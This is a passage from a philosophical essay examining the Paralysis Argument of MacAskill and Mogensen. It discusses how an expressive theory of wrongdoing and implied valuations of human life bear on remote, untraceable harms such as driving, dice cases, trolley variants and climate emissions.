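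If jurors are harder on a company for having weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save, their reaction may lead to more deaths. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* traces one company's failure to think systematically about safety to the courts' past hostility to such analyses. It proposes shielding companies that do them from legal penalties and having those companies put a higher value on life than they have in the past. Without the higher value, the protection would be hard to justify, because a company could price its customers' lives at a few thousand dollars each, leave out a safety device, and cite its analysis as evidence that it cared about their safety.

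## Judging deaths that are foreseen but cannot be traced to anyone

The heater firm knew that its heater would probably kill some of its customers, but not which ones. There is a serious argument that someone who drives to the supermarket for a pint of milk will cause more deaths than the firm did, though she would be surprised to hear that she will cause any. Those deaths would be epistemically remote harms, meaning that once she has heard the argument, she has good reason to expect them but can't say who will die, how or when. An expressive theorist has to decide whether driving to buy milk shows even less regard for life than selling a dangerous heater.

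### How a pint of milk leads to paralysis

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) begins with the biology of conception. A car on the road slightly delays or speeds up other drivers, and some of them will conceive a child later that day. A typical ejaculation contains about 200 million sperm, so a difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which one fertilises the egg, and therefore which child is conceived.

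MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception if it affects 700,000 days of other people's lives in any way. They accept that one trip to the supermarket may affect fewer days than that, but it still creates a significant risk. Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, put the threshold at only 7,500 days. The argument doesn't depend on which figure is right, because a small change to someone's day can alter the rest of her life.

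The new child will grow up, delay other drivers and have children. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in every 1,000 kill somebody. So some people who would have lived if you had stayed at home will die on the road. Others will live because the driver who would have killed them never existed. MacAskill and Mogensen expect the deaths caused and the deaths prevented each to grow over the generations into the hundreds or thousands, and perhaps the millions.

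Consequentialists can say that the deaths and rescues cancel out, leaving only the benefit of getting the milk to consider. The argument troubles people who think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But it needs more than that belief, because the same act can both kill and save. In a case from the philosopher Philippa Foot, you are driving along a narrow path to rescue five people from the tide, and someone ahead can't get out of your way. Most people think you may not run her over, even to save the five. To explain this, MacAskill and Mogensen follow Shelly Kagan in adding a second principle, that the reasons against harming people are stronger than the reasons for benefiting them by the same amount.

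They also argue that you get no special credit for doing good with your own hands. Suppose you have the only vial of a drug. You can save one person with it, or let someone else use it to save five people whom you can't reach. You should obviously give up the vial. The rest of the argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Whether you drive or stay at home, many people will die and many will escape death in ways you can't foresee. You have no reason to expect a better balance from one choice than from the other.
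2. If you drive, you cause these deaths and rescues. If you sit still, you only allow them.
3. Causing deaths is worse than allowing them, and causing rescues doesn't make up for it.
4. The effects you can't foresee matter far more than the ones you can, because there are so many more of them.
5. So you should do as little as possible.

To see how the principles combine, suppose that driving and staying at home would each lead to 1,000 deaths and 1,000 rescues. Count each death you cause as −2, each death you allow as −1, and each rescue as +1 whether you cause it or allow it. Driving then scores −1,000 and staying at home scores 0. The benefit of getting a pint of milk can't make up the difference. Even saving a child's life might not, because the child's descendants will cause deaths and rescues for as long as civilisation lasts.

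MacAskill and Mogensen compare the conclusion to the Jain practice of *sallekhana*, in which a person sits motionless until she starves. They think the conclusion is absurd and that anyone who holds the two principles must find a way out, though MacAskill recalls in the interview that an editor at one journal asked what was absurd about it. Their preferred way out is to devote your life to improving the very long-term future, where the expected benefits may be large enough to justify the harms. *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism*, an essay on an online forum, objects that this doesn't work, because by the same reasoning someone who makes a long human future more likely also becomes responsible for all the harms in it.

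### The reply that the driver disregards nobody

MacAskill and Mogensen answer six objections, but they don't discuss what the drive expresses. An expressive theorist could reply that it shows no disregard for anyone. The heater firm could fit a cheap valve, but the driver has no similar precaution to take. She has just as much reason to expect deaths if she stays at home, and she can't identify anyone whose chances would improve if she did. So even great concern for strangers wouldn't give her a reason not to drive.

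Rule R supports this reply. Wanting milk is a good reason to drive to the shop unless an unintended consequence ought to weigh decisively against driving. The possible deaths weigh against it, but the possible rescues seem to weigh just as much in favour.

The reply doesn't depend on the driver's ignorance. MacAskill points out in the interview that once someone has explained the argument to you, the deaths are foreseeable, although you can't foresee any particular person's death. A driver who has read the paper can still say that she considered the victims and found nothing she could do for them.

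This makes the reply different from the closest objection that MacAskill and Mogensen do consider, which comes from the philosopher James Lenman. He thinks we should ordinarily ignore effects that even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee. In his view, non-consequentialists should accept the limits of their knowledge and try to live "virtuously, with dignity and mutual respect".

MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foreseeable" could mean here. If it meant "certain", we could endanger people as recklessly as we liked. If it meant "more probable than some fixed threshold", it would give the wrong answer in a case they call Button. You are about to press a button that will bring you a modest benefit but has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. You then learn that it has the same chance of killing a million people instead. You clearly need to think again, but under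 the fixed threshold those deaths would still not count as foreseeable.

An expressive theorist can agree with them about Button. Suppose pressing the button brings a benefit worth $1 and has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing. If it would kill one person, pressing it is consistent with valuing a life at up to $1 billion. If it would kill a million people, the limit falls to $1,000. A tiny probability therefore doesn't excuse anyone when enough lives depend on it. So the driver's defence has to be that the deaths and rescues balance, not that each death is unlikely or unforeseeable.

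### Four ways for a harm to be remote

The driver's victims are remote from her in several ways, and that remoteness, rather than the balance, may be what clears her of wrongdoing. We can check this with the cases below, each of which isolates one kind of remoteness.

| Case | What makes the harm remote | Does this remove the disregard? |
|---|---|---|
| Arms Trader | Other people do the killing | No |
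| Mystery Box | Nobody knows how the act causes the death | No |
| The bomb in the forest | Nobody knows who will die | No |
| The drive | The chances of causing a death and a rescue are equal | Apparently |

In Arms Trader, a dictator offers to buy weapons from you. You know that he will use them to murder civilians, and that a competitor will sell them to him if you refuse. MacAskill and Mogensen use the case against philosophers who suggest that we don't do harm when the harm comes about through someone else's free choice. The two grant that it can sound odd to say that the trader killed anyone. But we have no trouble saying that Hitler and Stalin killed millions, though they acted through intermediaries.

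The implied valuation doesn't help us judge the trader. The dictator will get his weapons anyway, so the sale causes no additional expected deaths and is consistent with valuing a life at any amount. But the trader shows contempt for the civilians by treating his profit as a good enough reason to take part in murdering them, which is grounds for condemning him under Rule R. The case also makes the driver harder to defend, because it shows that an act can express disregard without changing the expected number of deaths. Her defender can answer that her trip doesn't serve anybody's plan to kill.

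In Mystery Box, an illusionist called Fantastico invites you to press a button on a huge opaque box. The box contains millions of mechanisms that nobody understands, but he tells you that when they finish, the person in the middle of the front row will be dead. If you press the button, you clearly harm that person, and you also show how little you care about them. MacAskill and Mogensen use this case against theories, such as Fiona Woollard's, that put a condition on every link between an act and a harm. One of the millions of unknown links probably fails the condition, so these theories seem to imply that you haven't done harm.

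In the interview, MacAskill gives the example of someone who leaves a bomb in a forest, where it will eventually kill a person, though he doesn't expect it to kill anyone in particular. This is obviously wrong. Wiblin adds that it would make no difference if the bomb took a hundred years to go off, in which case the victim might not have been born when the bomber planted it.

MacAskill and Mogensen are mainly thinking of people who would have existed without the drive, and who die because of something done by a person who exists only because of it. Some others who die because of the drive would never have existed without it, so it may seem odd for them to complain. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would take hundreds or thousands of years before the drive affected only people who owed it their existence.

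It would be appalling to drive to the supermarket for milk if you knew that each trip led to 1,000 deaths and no rescues, even if the deaths came about by the same obscure routes, through other people's choices, and nobody could identify the victims. These three kinds of remoteness therefore don't excuse the driver, even in combination. If she has an excuse, it must come from the rescues.

### What the drive implies about the value of a life

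The implied valuation shows how much this excuse depends on counting deaths and rescues equally. Let B be the value of the trip to the driver and V the value she puts on saving a life. She expects to cause N deaths and N rescues. Suppose that killing someone counts k times as much as saving someone.

- If she stays at home, the deaths and rescues that she allows cancel out, so the value is 0.
- If she drives, she gains B, gains NV from the rescues, and loses kNV from the deaths.
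- Driving makes sense by her own standards only if B + NV − kNV is at least 0.
- So B must be at least (k − 1)NV.

If killing and saving count equally, k is 1 and the right-hand side is 0. Driving for any benefit is then consistent with placing any value on a life, however high. But if k is 2 and N is 1,000, the trip must be worth at least 1,000 lives. The last row of the table shows that a much smaller difference between killing and saving is also a problem. That row again values a life at $9.1 million, the American transport figure.

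| k | What the trip must be worth | Most that she can value a life if the trip is worth $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anything above zero | No limit |
| 2 | 1,000 lives, or $9.1 billion | $0.01 |
| 1.01 | 10 lives, or $91 million | $1 |

*Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that MacAskill and Mogensen never show that harms count for so much more than benefits that everyday acts are wrong. It notes that having a child, like driving, leads to countless harms and benefits that people can't foresee. Most non-consequentialists think having children is permissible, so they must think the benefits are great enough to justify the harms, and they can say the same about driving. If harms count twice as much as benefits, 2,000 rescues would make up for 1,000 deaths.

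But the driver has no reason to expect twice as many rescues as deaths. The essay's argument works better if the benefits include all the pleasures of the people who come to exist because of her, as well as the lives they save. Even then, someone who believes in a strong prohibition on killing is unlikely to accept that we can make up for causing a death by giving enough other people happy lives.

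Expressive theorists have a different reason for setting k at 1. On the strong form of their theory, killing is worse than failing to save because of the attitude it usually expresses. A surgeon who kills one patient to save five treats the patient's body as something she may dispose of. The driver treats nobody this way, so the deaths she causes have no extra weight.

Under the weak form, an act can violate someone's rights without expressing disrespect. If the drive violates the rights of 1,000 people, the absence of disrespect makes it less seriously wrong, but not permissible. To show that the drive is permissible, a defender of the weak form therefore needs a separate argument that it doesn't violate anyone's rights.

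The strong form has a problem too. The implied valuation can't prove that the driver shows no disregard for her victims, because we assumed this when we set k at 1. If she owed more to the people she might kill than to the people she might save, ignoring the difference would be a way of disregarding her victims.

### The Dice of Fortuna

MacAskill and Mogensen's dice case, which they designed to resemble the drive, is the hardest for the expressive reply. A sealed box contains two enchanted dice, and you don't know how many sides they have. You get $1 for shaking the box. If you roll less than the average total, you save someone's life; otherwise, you kill someone. Most people think you shouldn't shake the box.

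The odds in this version aren't always even. With two ordinary dice, the average total is 7, but you have a 15/36 chance of rolling less than 7 and a 21/36 chance of rolling 7 or more. You are therefore more likely to kill than to save, by a margin of one in six. If you knew the dice were ordinary, you would be valuing a life at no more than $6, which is enough to condemn you. But Wiblin and Harris describe a version in which an even number saves a life, an odd number takes one, and you get $10. The odds are then equal, so your choice puts no upper limit on how much you value a life, yet shaking the box still seems wrong.

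MacAskill thinks that anyone who defends the drive must also accept that shaking the box is permissible. To resist this, an expressive theorist must find a difference between the two. *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), a blog post, reports David O'Brien's suggestion that constraints might apply only to intended harm, as in the doctrine of double effect. This would clear the driver, who doesn't intend anyone's death, but it would also clear someone who shakes the box, since she only wants the money.

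Rule R doesn't seem to do better, because a few dollars is a shabby reason to risk killing someone and a pint of milk isn't much better. Wiblin asks whether shaking the box would be more acceptable if you had to do it to go to work and live a normal life. MacAskill replies that perhaps morality can't require you to starve, but that most trips aren't needed to avoid starving, and you could easily give up an evening at the cinema.

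The size of the reward may also be irrelevant. If the dice really carry as much chance of good as of harm, nobody has explained why the reward would need to be large.

Even with equal totals, the drive and the dice may give individuals different chances. The drive is as likely to save any given stranger as to kill her, but the dice might save people who are dying in hospital and kill healthy people at random. Healthy people could then only lose from the roll, and they could complain that you had gambled with their lives for someone else's benefit. Neither version of the case specifies who is at risk.

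Suppose we remove this difference by making the dice as likely to save each person as to kill her. Shaking the box still seems wrong, but the reason may concern a person's standing rather than the weight we give her interests.

If a friend takes your savings and bets them on a fair coin toss, meaning to give you any winnings, she wrongs you because the money wasn't hers to bet, even though you lose nothing on average. Someone who shakes the box likewise gambles with a life that isn't theirs to risk.

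The comparison with money also suggests why the drive is different. Whenever you buy something, you slightly change what other people will earn and spend, which in the long run makes some strangers richer and others poorer. Nobody thinks that you have gambled with their savings. They have a claim that you not take their money, but this doesn't require you to stop buying things so that their fortunes turn out as they otherwise would have.

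This seems the best explanation available, but it is again open to the circularity objection, because it starts from what people can claim from one another. MacAskill and Mogensen could also point to Mystery Box, where a long and obscure causal route doesn't weaken the victim's claim.

*The Paralysis of Deontology?* suggests a less flattering explanation, that we attach too much importance to a harm when we can see or touch the victim and too little when the victim is distant and unknown. One death from a roll of the dice is much easier to picture than 1,000 deaths spread over several centuries. If that is the only difference, we should worry more about the drive or less about the dice. The test with 1,000 deaths and no rescues suggests that vividness isn't the full explanation, since those deaths are just as hard to picture and still seem to make the trip wrong. But it may well explain some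 of our horror at perfectly even dice.

### Whether sitting still leaves other people alone

Not shaking the box leaves it alone, but it is less clear that staying at home leaves the future alone. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed that you make something happen, rather than allow it, if most of the other ways you could have moved would not have led to it. If you walk away from a drowning man, you only allow his death, because he would also have drowned if you had danced or done almost anything else. If you strangle someone, you make the death happen, because very few other movements would have caused it.

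A person who sits completely still in her chair rules out nearly every way of moving, and a particular future depends on her stillness. On Bennett's account, she seems to bring about that future just as much as the driver brings about hers. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that although the whole course of history may depend on her stillness, any single death within it might have happened anyway. They add that critics often attack Bennett's account for what it implies about stillness. In one example, Henry is daydreaming in a sealed room while electric dust settles. If he doesn't move, the dust will complete a circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Bennett's account implies that Henry kills Bill, but most people would say that Henry lets him die.

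MacAskill and Mogensen may be right about this, but an expressive theorist can ask why it should matter to the driver. The person in the chair gives up her milk, and eventually her life, only to make sure that the deaths are not her doing. Nobody's prospects improve as a result, so Nye's charge of narcissism seems fair here.

### Whether it is enough that everyone would accept the act in advance

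If the drive is as likely to help each stranger as to harm them, nobody has a reason to object beforehand, and the driver benefits by getting milk. Economists call such a drive an ex ante Pareto improvement because it improves some people's prospects and worsens nobody's. Perhaps an act can't wrong anyone if everyone affected would have accepted it before knowing how it would turn out.

MacAskill says in the interview that favouring whatever improves everyone's prospects could solve this problem, but that it would bring non-consequentialists much closer to consequentialism. Suppose there are too few organ donors, so the government kills people chosen by lottery and uses each person's organs to save five others. This would raise everyone's life expectancy, but most non-consequentialists would still think it monstrous. MacAskill also mentions a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which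 shows that always favouring what improves everyone's prospects leads to utilitarianism if individual well-being meets certain fairly uncontroversial conditions.

The paper uses an example from Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance whose computer prevents it from braking for a pedestrian when stopping would cause more deaths among the patients on board than it would prevent. Everyone in the town is equally likely to be a pedestrian or a patient, so the ambulance improves everyone's chances of survival. MacAskill and Mogensen still think it would be wrong for the town to use it. They would say the same if the town wanted the ambulance because it was more efficient in other ways, so they don't think the problem is that people are getting a machine to do what would be wrong for a human driver to do.

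An expressive theorist can explain why the organ lottery is wrong and still defend the drive. Unlike the driver, the officials running the lottery must at some point take hold of a particular man who wants to live and cut out his organs. Even if he would have accepted the lottery last year, they are now treating his body as public property.

The ambulance case is harder, because nobody chooses to run over a particular pedestrian. The townspeople have each accepted the same risk in return for the same protection, so it is hard to see whom they have failed to respect, even if we could say that they have agreed in advance to treat whoever is in the road as an obstacle. Those who find the ambulance unacceptable probably need to appeal to the pedestrian's rights.

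### People in suitcases

Kowalczyk (2022), in *People in Suitcases*, argues that it is inconsistent to let people's prospects override the prohibition on killing only when we don't know who will die. He imagines three people, each trapped in a suitcase. A runaway trolley is heading for two of the suitcases, and the third is on a footbridge above the track. Someone has shuffled the suitcases, so nobody knows who is where. You can push a lever to drop the third suitcase in front of the trolley, which will kill the person inside and save the other two. This would cut each person's risk of death from two in three to one in three.

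| View | If nobody knows who is where | If everybody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Permissivism | Push | Push |
| Ex-ante deontology | Push | Don't push |
| Ex-post deontology | Don't push | Don't push |

Ex-ante deontology resembles the expressive defence of the drive. Kowalczyk notes that Nozick justified constraints by saying that the victim of a sacrifice gets nothing in return. When nobody knows who is on the footbridge, pushing is in everyone's interest, so it may seem to sacrifice nobody.

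A problem arises when you learn more before you have finished acting. Suppose the lever is rusty, so you must start pushing at noon and keep pushing until the trolley arrives at 1.15. At one o'clock you will see who is in which suitcase. At noon, pushing is in everyone's interest, so you start. At one o'clock you see that A is on the footbridge and that pushing is no longer in her interest, so you stop. B and C die anyway, and A is left shaken by having watched you try to kill her, so it would have been better never to have touched the lever.

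You might avoid this by taking account of what you will do later. Kowalczyk therefore changes the case so that you can push at noon or wait until one o'clock, and pushing early will traumatise the two survivors. You know that if you wait, you will see who is on the footbridge and won't push. So you push at noon, although pushing at one would have saved the same two people without the trauma. This is a strange way to show respect for people, since you hurt two of them to stay ignorant.

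Another response is to make a plan at noon and stick to it whatever you learn. Judith Jarvis Thomson once held a view like this. Kowalczyk objects that this makes what you may do depend too much on the distant past. If you had foreseen in 1990 that these three people would end up in this situation, whether you may push the lever in 2020 could depend on whether you had also foreseen who would be in which suitcase.

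Refusing to push the lever in any version also raises a problem. Kowalczyk adapts a case from Caspar Hare with three buttons, one for each person. Each button moves one person to the matching position on a second track, where a falling suitcase will stop another trolley. Pressing a button cuts that person's risk of death from two in three to one in three and affects nobody else, so it seems right to press it. But pressing all three has the same result as pushing the lever. Someone who refuses to push the lever must therefore prefer one button to none, two to one, three to two, and none to three, which is circular. Kowalczyk calls it "causal fetishism" to refuse a button that affects only A and helps her, because this puts how a death comes about above the interests of the only person concerned. He concludes that we should accept a more consequentialist morality.

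Expressive theorists can explain why knowledge makes a difference, since our attitudes to people depend on what we know about them. The problems in these cases remain, but they arise because you learn, between one decision and the next, who will die, and the driver will never learn this in time to act on it.

Suppose she did know who would die. As she picks up her keys, an infallible oracle hands her two lists. One names 1,000 people who will die if she drives and live if she stays home. The other names 1,000 people who will die if she stays home and live if she drives. Choosing between them based on whether she wants milk now seems outrageous, although no more lives depend on her than before. She might even wish she had never met the oracle. If the drive was innocent before she saw the lists, that was partly because she didn't know what they would tell her.

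### Climate harm and unfinished acts

Greenhouse gas emissions lack the balance between expected deaths and rescues that protects the driver, though they may also seem to cause remote harm that nobody can trace. A comment on *Deontology the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* distinguishes two senses in which emissions might cause a flood in Lisbon. In one sense, almost anything anyone did long ago caused the flood, because the weather would have been different without it. In the other, emissions caused the flood because they made such floods more likely. Only the second sense gives us a reason to expect more deaths than rescues.

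So the driver's exhaust raises a different moral problem from her effect on traffic, and we can apply the implied valuation to it in the ordinary way. Suppose, in an invented example, that a long flight's emissions cause 0.0001 more deaths than they prevent, and that the flight is worth $500 to the passenger. Her choice to fly then implies that she values a life at no more than $5 million, which is too low by the American transport standard. If the flight is worth $2,000 to her, the limit is $20 million. MacAskill notes that people who think harming counts for more than benefiting should want to cut emissions further than an economist would, perhaps to zero, because the people who gain from burning fuel are not the people who suffer from it. An expressive theorist could agree that the passenger should give extra weight to people who get nothing from her flight.

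In *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences* (2023), Charlotte Unruh discusses the Paralysis Argument as a challenge to the view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh turns to cases of "letting oneself do harm", which Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna had raised as a difficulty for deontologists. Suppose you light a bonfire and later notice it spreading toward a neighbour's house. Doing nothing would differ from a passer-by's failure to help, because you lit the fire, but it would also differ from setting fire to the house in the ordinary way. Unruh argues that climate change has a similar structure, and that deontologists need an account of such cases to give useful guidance about it.

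Her comparison matters to an expressive theory because the attitude may come after the act. Someone who burned coal in 1900 had little reason to think it would hurt anyone, so burning it showed no disregard for people living today. But once people know what their emissions will do and can still prevent some of the damage, they can show disregard by letting it happen. The driver's position is different because, even after reading the argument about the milk, she doesn't know which of the deaths to prevent or how to prevent them.
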